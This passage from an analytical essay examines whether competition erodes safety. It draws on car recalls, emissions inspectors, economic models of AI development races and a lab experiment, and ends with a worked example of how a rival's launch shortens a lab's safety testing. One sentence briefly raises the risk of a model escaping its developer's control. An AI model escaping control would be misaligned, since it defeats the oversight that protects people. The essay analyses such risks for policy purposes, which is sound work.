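The larger difference is that a scientist can redo a poor structure. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, although the first improvement took three years on average and usually meant starting again with new crystals. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The data end in 2018, before AI could predict many structures without experiments. Hill and Stein (2026) describe that change in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

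Some faults in an AI model are easier to fix than a bad crystal, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it within days. But if people have already used the model to do serious harm, an update comes too late for the victims, as a recall does for a patient who has taken contaminated pills. A developer that has let others download the model can't take it back.

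## Cars: the timing of recalls and the leniency of competing inspectors

US carmakers have recalled faulty cars since the 1960s, but the number of recalls is an unreliable measure of safety. A recall happens only if a car has a defect, someone discovers it and the company decides to announce it. Suppose one company builds cars with 20 defects, finds half of them and announces eight. Another builds cars with 10 defects, finds nine and announces all nine. The second company has safer cars and better tests, but more recalls. If it then cut its testing, its record would probably look better for a while.

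Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, models defects that arrive at the rate λ − x, where x is the firm's effort and λ is the rate with no effort. In the model, the law forces the firm to compensate customers for every defect, so no defect stays hidden and buyers take each recall as a sign of low effort. In practice firms have more choice about recalls, and Astvansh, Antia and Tellis point out in *Product Recall* that a recall can also be an act of social responsibility or a voluntary disclosure of bad news. Jovanovic cites an estimate that a firm's market value falls by 12 times the direct cost of a recall. A penalty that large gives firms equally strong reasons to prevent defects and to keep quiet about those they find.

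The American recall procedure gives carmakers ample room to delay. Jia (2024), in *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, explains that drivers can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which may investigate and ask for a recall. The carmaker can recall the car at any point, or it can refuse, argue its case at a public hearing and challenge a final order in court. Jia describes a study by Eilert and colleagues in which more severe problems took longer to reach a recall. Some delay is innocent, though. In Jia's own sample of 991 car recalls, companies acted faster when complaints closely matched the eventual defect and more slowly when the complaints varied widely.

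### Waiting for a rival to go first

A company that has found a defect may also watch what its rivals do. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, looked for this in 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013. Their statistical model, a Hawkes process, was built for events that set off further events. In simplified form, the rate at which a car model is recalled is

recall rate = background rate + Σ θ·e^(−ω·d)

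The background rate depends on the company, the date and features such as the model's age. Each recent recall by another company adds θ to the recall rate, and this addition fades at speed ω as d, the number of days since that recall, increases. A recall counts as a leader if the background rate explains it best, and as a follower if rivals' recalls explain it best.

On this basis, 73% of the recalls fell into clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 followers. The leader's shares fell by up to 67% more than the followers'. Companies that followed late in a cluster were less protected than those that followed early, and the leader's shares fell further the longer it had been since the last cluster. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) gives a later example. On 21 August 2017 Ford announced a recall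 over leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses.

An invented example shows why a company might wait. Going first would cost it $100 million in market value and following would cost $60 million. Each month of waiting costs it $10 million in complaints and legal risk. If r is the chance that a rival announces a recall during the next month, the expected cost in millions of waiting that month and then recalling the car is

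10 + 60r + 100(1 − r) = 110 − 40r

This is less than 100 whenever r is above 25%, so the company waits if it thinks a rival is at least moderately likely to move. Drivers bear the risk while it waits, and the company's $10 million reflects only part of that risk.

The evidence that companies wait for a rival's recall before announcing their own is indirect, since nobody observed a manager doing so. Roddel leaves open whether companies time their recalls consciously. The 73% also can't be read as the share of recalls that rivals caused, because there was a recall every five or six days on average and many would have fallen close together by chance. In a simpler test by the same team, a recall on any one of the previous 15 days raised the chance of another by only about 2% to 8%.

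Shared suppliers can't explain most of the pattern. Carmakers that share one might discover the same fault at the same time, but only 81 of the 266 clusters had a follower that involved the same component as the leader. A burst of attention from the press or the regulator could still have prompted several companies to issue recalls at once.

If the researchers are right, rivals affect when a carmaker discloses a defect. This is weak evidence about how hard the company works on safety, because it can only delay disclosing a defect it has already found. The researchers also studied the everyday presence of other carmakers, not a competitive shock. Late disclosure can still kill people. In a passage Roddel quotes, the study links Toyota's recall for unintended acceleration to 37 deaths and General Motors' recall of ignition switches to 124. Both companies hesitated after they knew of the defects,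 though there is no sign that they were waiting for a rival.

Kaitlin Wowak, who worked on this study and the one about drug recalls, suggests the simple remedy of requiring carmakers to report when they became aware of a defect. Makers of drugs and medical devices have to give the FDA this date, but according to Wowak, NHTSA doesn't require it of carmakers. With the date, a regulator could at least tell whether a company was slow to discover a defect or slow to disclose it.

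### Competition, debt and recalls

Other researchers have used recalls to measure quality. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Companies with more debt or a higher risk of bankruptcy were more likely to have a recall. This fits a theory that a company close to bankruptcy will reduce quality to survive the year, even if it loses customers later.

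Kini and colleagues found that companies with larger market shares, or in more concentrated industries, were more likely to have a recall. They conclude that firms with market power let quality slip, and compare this with Mazzeo's finding that flights ran later on routes with less competition. I put limited weight on this evidence.

A company with a large market share usually sells more products, so it has more that can go wrong. A company with many rivals may also be more willing to conceal a minor defect, as generic drug makers seem to have done.

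The evidence on debt is stronger. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) uses two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across whole industries and that the companies had not caused. Companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress had more frequent and more severe recalls. So did those with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began. Their products had probably become worse. Greater honesty about defects is an unlikely explanation, because a company short of cash has good reason to put off an expensive recall.

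A new rival might therefore keep a healthy company careful but drive an indebted one to save money on quality. No study appears to isolate a sudden entry of rivals into the car market and follow what the established makers did about safety. The only study Astvansh and colleagues cite on competition as a cause of recalls is the one of drug makers. Jia's longer list of research on the causes of recalls adds one on foreign competition, but that study is not specifically about cars.

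*The Impact of Foreign Competition on Domestic Firms' Product Quality* (Lam, Ding and Dong, 2022) comes closest to filling the gap. It treats large cuts in import tariffs as competitive shocks and compares US firms that were exposed to the cuts with firms that were not. Jia gives the sample as 948 firms between 1991 and 2016. Product quality fell at the exposed firms relative to the others. The decline was smaller at firms that had spare resources, spent heavily on research or sold distinctive products instead of competing on cost. This agrees with Prince and Simon's finding that airlines became less punctual when low-cost rivals arrived. But the tariff study concerns product quality in general, and safety may not have changed in the same way.

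### Inspectors who compete for customers

In the car industry, the evidence about inspectors is much better than the evidence about manufacturers. New York State licenses private garages, most of which also do repairs, to test whether cars pollute too much. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less.

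Fixed prices may have helped English hospitals to compete on care because patients want to get well, but drivers want their cars to pass an emissions test even when the cars pollute too much. A garage might earn something from repairing a car it fails, but the owner can take the car elsewhere. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and typically about half of such a bill is gross profit, so a loyal customer is worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

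Cheating is fairly easy. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase them beforehand, for example by disconnecting the battery. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the car has been driven far enough since the reset for its computer to detect a fault. Cars from 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators still unset, while newer cars are allowed only one.

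Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. After adjusting for mileage, age, make, model and neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so this increase amounts to turning roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

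Over the four years, at least 39,000 tests that ended in a pass would have ended in a failure if no garage had had a rival nearby. This count could understate the harm, since the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions. The harm falls on the public rather than on the garage or its customer.

Bennett and colleagues concede that they can't prove competition was the cause. Drivers in areas with many garages might look after their cars better, but then every kind of car should pass more often there. Instead, each additional rival raised the pass rate of cars built before 2001 by about a quarter of a point and had almost no effect on newer cars, which are harder to pass by erasing codes. It also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages. At the 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars,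 pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. These patterns are hard to explain unless garages were lenient to keep customers.

The researchers also argue that new garages lead the race to the bottom, which somewhat overstates their results. Each rival made both kinds of garage more lenient, raising the pass rate by about 0.29 points at a new garage and 0.07 at an established one. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage was stricter than an established one by almost a point. By these figures, a new garage would need more than four rivals within two blocks to become the more lenient of the two, and only about 6% of facilities had that many.

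Government checks did not stop this. In 2010 the state audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The emissions standard was meant to be a safety floor, but the state left enforcement to businesses that drivers choose and pay.

Paid testers of any product are in the same position if the company they test can choose them and take its future business elsewhere. More choice of testers may then weaken the tests. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for, rose after a third agency entered the market. The ratings were inflated even though investors rely on them, which should have made a reputation for accuracy valuable to the agencies.

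Inspectors who are independent of a vehicle's owner are not necessarily stricter either. After the same adjustments, facilities that test their own organisations' vehicles had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than garages open to the public. Their vehicles may have been used more heavily, but these facilities also had no customers to lose by failing a vehicle.

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the tested company to choose the tester, so that strict testers don't lose work. Precise rules can also help, as the results for newer cars suggest, but only where the rule-maker knows exactly what to measure. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models depend far more on the tester's judgement than emissions tests do, so who picks and pays the tester probably matters more in AI testing.

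## AI race models and a laboratory experiment

Economists who model AI races assume that the firm that finishes first gets much of the reward, as in the race among structural biologists, and that a disaster at any firm hurts them all. By contrast, an airline that skimps on maintenance mostly endangers its own passengers, and its rivals stay in business if one of its planes crashes. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model in which several teams race to build the first advanced AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

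The shared danger ought to make firms careful, but later models give different results on when it does. Those results are derived from the models' assumptions, and none comes from measuring how a real developer behaved.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

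A hypothetical contest shows why more firms can mean less safety. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. A firm with no rivals wins whatever it does. With one equal rival, spending 10% more on speed raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With nine equal rivals, the same increase raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. If only the winner's precautions matter, the firm's safety work also matters less with nine rivals than with one, because it wins one time in ten instead of one in two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

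They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100 whether or not it took part, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Achieving AGI is then worth

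0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20

If two rivals are racing, a third firm that stays out can expect to lose 60. If it joins as an equal, it wins a third of the time and can expect to lose about 47, so it joins. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it joins, so it may as well try to win.

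The example assumes that the third firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. If staying out would reduce the chance of catastrophe to below about 47%, the firm would do better to stay out. A lab that argues it must race because others will is therefore also claiming that staying out would make little difference to the risk. The model cannot show whether that is true of any particular lab.

Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but they make it more dangerous when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

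A credible promise to go slower can make rivals slow down too. In the invented contest, if two firms each spend 10 units on speed, one more unit would raise a firm's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. If its rival binds itself to spend only 5, the same unit adds 2.1 points, so the firm gains slightly less from speed. The firm is also more likely to win, which makes its own precautions matter more. Neither effect holds if the firm expects its rival to speed up again soon. A lab that holds back a single AI model, as some have, promises much less than the binding limit on spending assumed here.

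A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) found that two rivals are the most dangerous number and that firms become less reckless as more are added. In that model, safety uses no resources. Each firm decides how tightly to restrict its AI, looser restrictions give it a stronger product, and the least restricted product determines the risk for everyone. When N firms are level, the gain from loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. Most of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe does not depend on N.

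Both conclusions follow from their assumptions. Which one fits AI depends partly on whether safety work competes with speed for the same staff and chips. Running evaluations often does, but deciding which actions a finished model may take on its own does so less often.

Polborn also shows that firms drop all their restrictions if even a small technical lead nearly always decides the winner. They do so even when winning is worth very little compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe. How much a lead improves a firm's chance of winning may therefore matter more than the number of rivals.

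### When two firms can hold back

In those models each firm chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of a firm's top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

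In the simplest version, the risk is a constant h per year whenever the leader is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain restraint;
- if h lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last;
- if h is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but permanent racing cannot.

If α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety advances at half of top speed, the thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. The lower threshold is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of advancing only as fast as safety does. If the risk is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing, and an agreement to slow down would make them poorer.

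The public might still want the firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and point out that firms would find restraint easier if they also counted the losses to society. In this example, a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe would be too low to restrain the firms, though most people would probably find it intolerable.

Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make slowing down a mistake. Above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

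In this model's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits if safety is not too far behind. Both keep pace with safety only after that. A developer that a rival has just overtaken would therefore speed up even when both firms cooperate, and this is dangerous only if the rival refuses to wait.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide a new model for six months, it can race for six months before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of top speed, the firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay in detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

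*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone, because the same risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits reduces the danger to itself, so a higher risk can restrain it. The models differ on whether one firm's caution makes that firm safer. The answer may depend on the kind of harm, since a lab can reduce the chance that its own model escapes its control but not the chance that a rival's does.

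### Splitting the pressure to race into parts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the pressure to race comes from the prize for leading and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

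Delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the risk. Let V be the reduction that one more month of delay brings when every lab slows down. With N labs, each counts only V/N as its own benefit from slowing down. Delay costs the lab r a month because it gets its reward later, and it also costs the lab some of its chance of winning. That second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying through by N, a lab accepts another month of delay only if

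V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that slows every lab leaves their odds of winning unchanged, and the whole reduction in risk counts towards the decision, so the labs accept the month's delay if V ≥ r. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With these values, racing labs require a risk reduction of about 8.3% a month, while labs under a common rule require only 0.25%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing labs' requirement.

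At this setting, racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and face a 6% chance. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would be 12%. If each lab instead bore the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

Gan's headline figure, that removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule, holds only if the contest is removed before each lab is made to bear the full danger it creates. In the reverse order, removing the contest closes the last 39% of the gap. The two figures average about 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest no longer explains most of the gap.

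These figures rest on a scenario and an assumption, not on estimates of how real labs behave. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan then sets κ so that labs in the model choose that half, which means the contest's 7.5 points are whatever the other two forces don't account for. No value of κ works if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%, though a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

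The model is more useful for comparing policies. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also put more into capability research because each would still gain as much from speed. More safety effort would still improve the outcome, but by less than if the labs' speed stayed the same.

Gan uses this result to predict that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because the accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. This prediction depends on the assumption that labs choose their speed the way the model describes. The model also doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

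Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one lab can achieve by promising restraint. When one of the three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. If one lab slows down only a little, its rivals may speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize.

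### Choosing a release date

A lab facing a rival's launch usually has to decide only when to release a nearly finished model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two firms whose products become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. A firm with no rival would release its product once its rate of improvement fell to the rate at which delay reduced the value of the firm's profits.

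A small advantage for the first firm to release can shorten development a lot. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is a perfect product, and future profits lose 10% of their value a year. A firm without a rival would work for about 29 months and reach a quality of 0.91. If there is a rival and the first to release gets 60% of the market, Qi's equations imply that after about nine months, when quality is only 0.51, a firm would rather release first than wait and come second.

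This example probably exaggerates the effect, because the first firm keeps its 60% even after a much better product appears. If customers switch easily, being first is worth less. But Qi also assumes that buyers value every safety improvement, even hidden ones, which makes the firms in the model more patient than real ones might be.

Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period before release could make products worse. If a firm has to stop development when it submits a model for review, it will submit earlier to keep its place in the queue. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem because an unfinished product would fail it. The result depends on development stopping during the wait, so a rule that let labs keep testing and fixing a model in that time might work better.

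Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back so that a rival tries the risky technology first and everyone learns from the result. Premature release becomes more likely when being first is very profitable and the firms' technologies are similar. A rival's launch could therefore make a lab either hurry or wait to see what goes wrong.

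### An experiment with paired volunteers

Models cannot show whether people in a race behave this way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other company.

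In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe and an unsafe move. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more points straight away, whatever the opponent did. After each round, players saw both moves and both positions. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

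A player who won or tied risked a personal setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in the 90% group would therefore do much better if both chose safe, but either could exploit the other's restraint. Against an opponent who always chose safe, a single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize, at a 10% risk of losing it.

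Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected more safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players made unsafe moves 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its players chose the unsafe option more often, 64% of the time. But the maximum risk may not explain the whole difference. The groups took part on different dates, and about two-thirds of the 10% group were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group.

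The experiment's best-known result comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), measured as a change in the log odds. An opponent's unsafe move therefore multiplies the odds (the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one) by e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. These figures apply to a player whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

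The size of the effect is uncertain. A different regression, of the type the researchers had preregistered, gives a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), at which the same player's chance would rise only from 50% to 57%. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that neither estimate isolates cause and effect, because each move depends on all the earlier events in the game.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, a player one step further behind was more likely to choose unsafe, by about 7 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. This is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis excludes players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

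Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled a population whose members copy successful strategies. In the 10% game, the most successful strategy was to choose unsafe every time. In the 60% game, it was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and in the 90% game, it was to start safe and then do the same. The model fits the data best when success hardly affects which strategies spread, so it offers a possible explanation of the behaviour but does not test that explanation.

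The experiment offers modest evidence about companies. The volunteers, who played for £2, had no safety team to overrule them, no regulator, no customers and no reputation to protect. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that distinguishes AI race models. Players also saw exactly how careful their opponent had been. A lab can see when a rival releases a model, but it usually can't see how thoroughly the rival tested it, and may wrongly assume that a quick release was careless.

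The experiment gives some reason to think that people match a competitor's risky moves even when they aren't especially inclined to take risks. It can't show that competition made participants less careful, because every participant had a rival from the first round. To test the effect of a competitive shock, researchers would have to let some people start alone and introduce a rival halfway through, or suddenly move one player's opponent several steps ahead.

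## What these findings predict for a lab facing a rival launch

Evidence from older industries is mixed, so it does not support a blanket prediction that AI developers become careless whenever a rival launches a strong model. Flights ran later when Southwest entered a route, but became more reliable when a merged airline entered one. More heart-attack patients died in English hospitals under one kind of competition, but probably not under another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition in AI does not always reduce safety either, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Anyone who predicts what a developer will do therefore has to specify the conditions, what the developer will cut first, and what observation would prove the prediction wrong.

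### Six conditions and where AI developers stand

Six conditions seem to have shaped the results in older industries: whether buyers could see the quality, whether prices could fall, how healthy the firm's finances were, whether the rival's advantage was cost or quality, whether there was a minimum safety standard, and whether finishing first brought its own reward.

Buyers of AI can see some kinds of safety but not others. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that businesses hesitate to use unreliable models for important work, so a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers. A rival's launch should leave that work intact or even increase it. But customers can't easily see when a developer has made a rare catastrophe less likely. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts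 wanted safety research given higher priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that they thought catastrophic risks were neglected. The survey measured experts' opinions rather than what developers do.

No regulator sets the price of AI models, so a developer can respond to a rival by charging less, perhaps much less. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, while the cost of producing one more page of text or code is approaching zero. Developers have to recover the training cost from their margins, which a price war would shrink. But if customers mostly want the most capable model, a rival's launch may barely affect prices. Developers would then resemble the airlines that kept their fares unchanged and improved their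 service.

Finances vary a lot between developers. Trout noted in 2025 that Google and Microsoft had revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes too little care if it mainly fears being ruined by poor profits, but may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears being ruined by the cost of an accident. Trout thinks many AI startups mainly fear falling behind.

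Anthropic and OpenAI looked richer a year later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These figures are not profits, and a company that raises money on this scale depends on investors' expectations, which a rival's launch can change quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If that was the real reason, Altman apparently expected public investors to add to the pressure.

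AI developers face rival models that are cheaper, more capable, or both. A cheaper model threatens the incumbent's margin and gives it a reason to save on staff and computing power, including those used for testing. A more capable model gives the incumbent a reason to hurry, but not necessarily to spend less. It might even hire more testers to finish sooner. When a rival model is both cheaper and more capable, it will be hard to tell whether price or capability caused the incumbent's response.

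Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a partial minimum standard for safety. The final code kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation that negotiators had discussed removing (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign it must also submit a safety report before release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though outside testers have often had much less.

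The American arrangements are weaker. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. President Trump then ordered officials to write a framework for these reviews, which remain voluntary, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

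The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Gan points out that companies need not publish the audit results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes independent audits but is not law.

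The most disputed of the six conditions is how much timing matters. In Gan's illustrative model, halving the prize for arriving early would cut the share of computing power that racing labs put into capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs keep some research private and publish the rest late. Investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue in early 2025, so they probably expected a few big winners. But any lead is less valuable when customers can switch models in an afternoon.

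On most of these conditions, developers resemble the English hospitals of the 1990s more than those of 2006.

### When to stop testing

An invented example shows how a rival's launch could shorten testing even at a developer that weighs the risks sensibly. Suppose the chance that a model still has an unfound serious fault after t weeks of testing is

0.3·e^(−0.25t)

The chance starts at 30%, and each week of testing removes about 22% of what is left. A fault that testers miss costs the developer $2 billion in repairs, compensation and lost customers. Each week of delay costs $50 million in sales. The expected total cost, in millions of dollars, is

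50t + 2,000 × 0.3·e^(−0.25t) = 50t + 600·e^(−0.25t)

The developer should stop when one more week of testing would reduce the expected loss by no more than the week costs:

150·e^(−0.25t) = 50, so t = 4·ln 3 ≈ 4.4 weeks

At that point, the chance of an undetected fault is 10%. If a rival's launch doubles the cost of a week's delay to $100 million, the best time to stop testing falls to 4·ln 1.5, or about 1.6 weeks, and the chance of an undetected fault rises to 20%. At $150 million a week, the developer would not test at all.

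How long the developer should keep testing depends on the sales it would lose by waiting longer, not on those it has already lost to the rival. The pressure to hurry therefore comes from customers who keep leaving until the developer responds. If a fifth of the customers instead leave on the day of the rival's launch and the rest stay, the developer has fewer sales to lose by waiting and should test for slightly longer.

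The $2 billion also leaves out harm to other people. If they would lose another $2 billion and the courts made the developer pay, its loss would double to $4 billion. That would exactly offset the doubled cost of delay, so the developer would again test for 4.4 weeks. But if it had only $3 billion to lose, it would stop after 3.2 weeks, with a 13% chance of a fault. Trout considers a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 the largest technology companies could have paid it, but several AI startups probably could not. The valuations of 2026 make this less of a worry for OpenAI and Anthropic, although a valuation is not cash and could collapse after a disaster.

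A mandatory minimum of four weeks of testing, about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, would change nothing before the rival's launch, because the developer already tests for longer. After the launch, it would keep the chance of a fault at 11% instead of 20%, at an expected cost to the developer of about $59 million. But the rule would set how long the developer tests, not how much effort it puts in. If the developer assigned half as many testers and testing went half as fast, the chance of a fault after four weeks would be 18%.

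Developers could also agree on a safety minimum among themselves, or test one another's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them even when cooperation would clearly help. An agreement to hold back products can look like an agreement to restrict output.

The example fits faults whose cost a company can record in its accounts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts ordinary product development, where testing mostly causes delay, with a race in which testing may determine whether an advanced AI is valuable or ruinous for everyone. A company's own losses could not reflect the full harm of such a disaster.

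### How to measure safety effort at a lab

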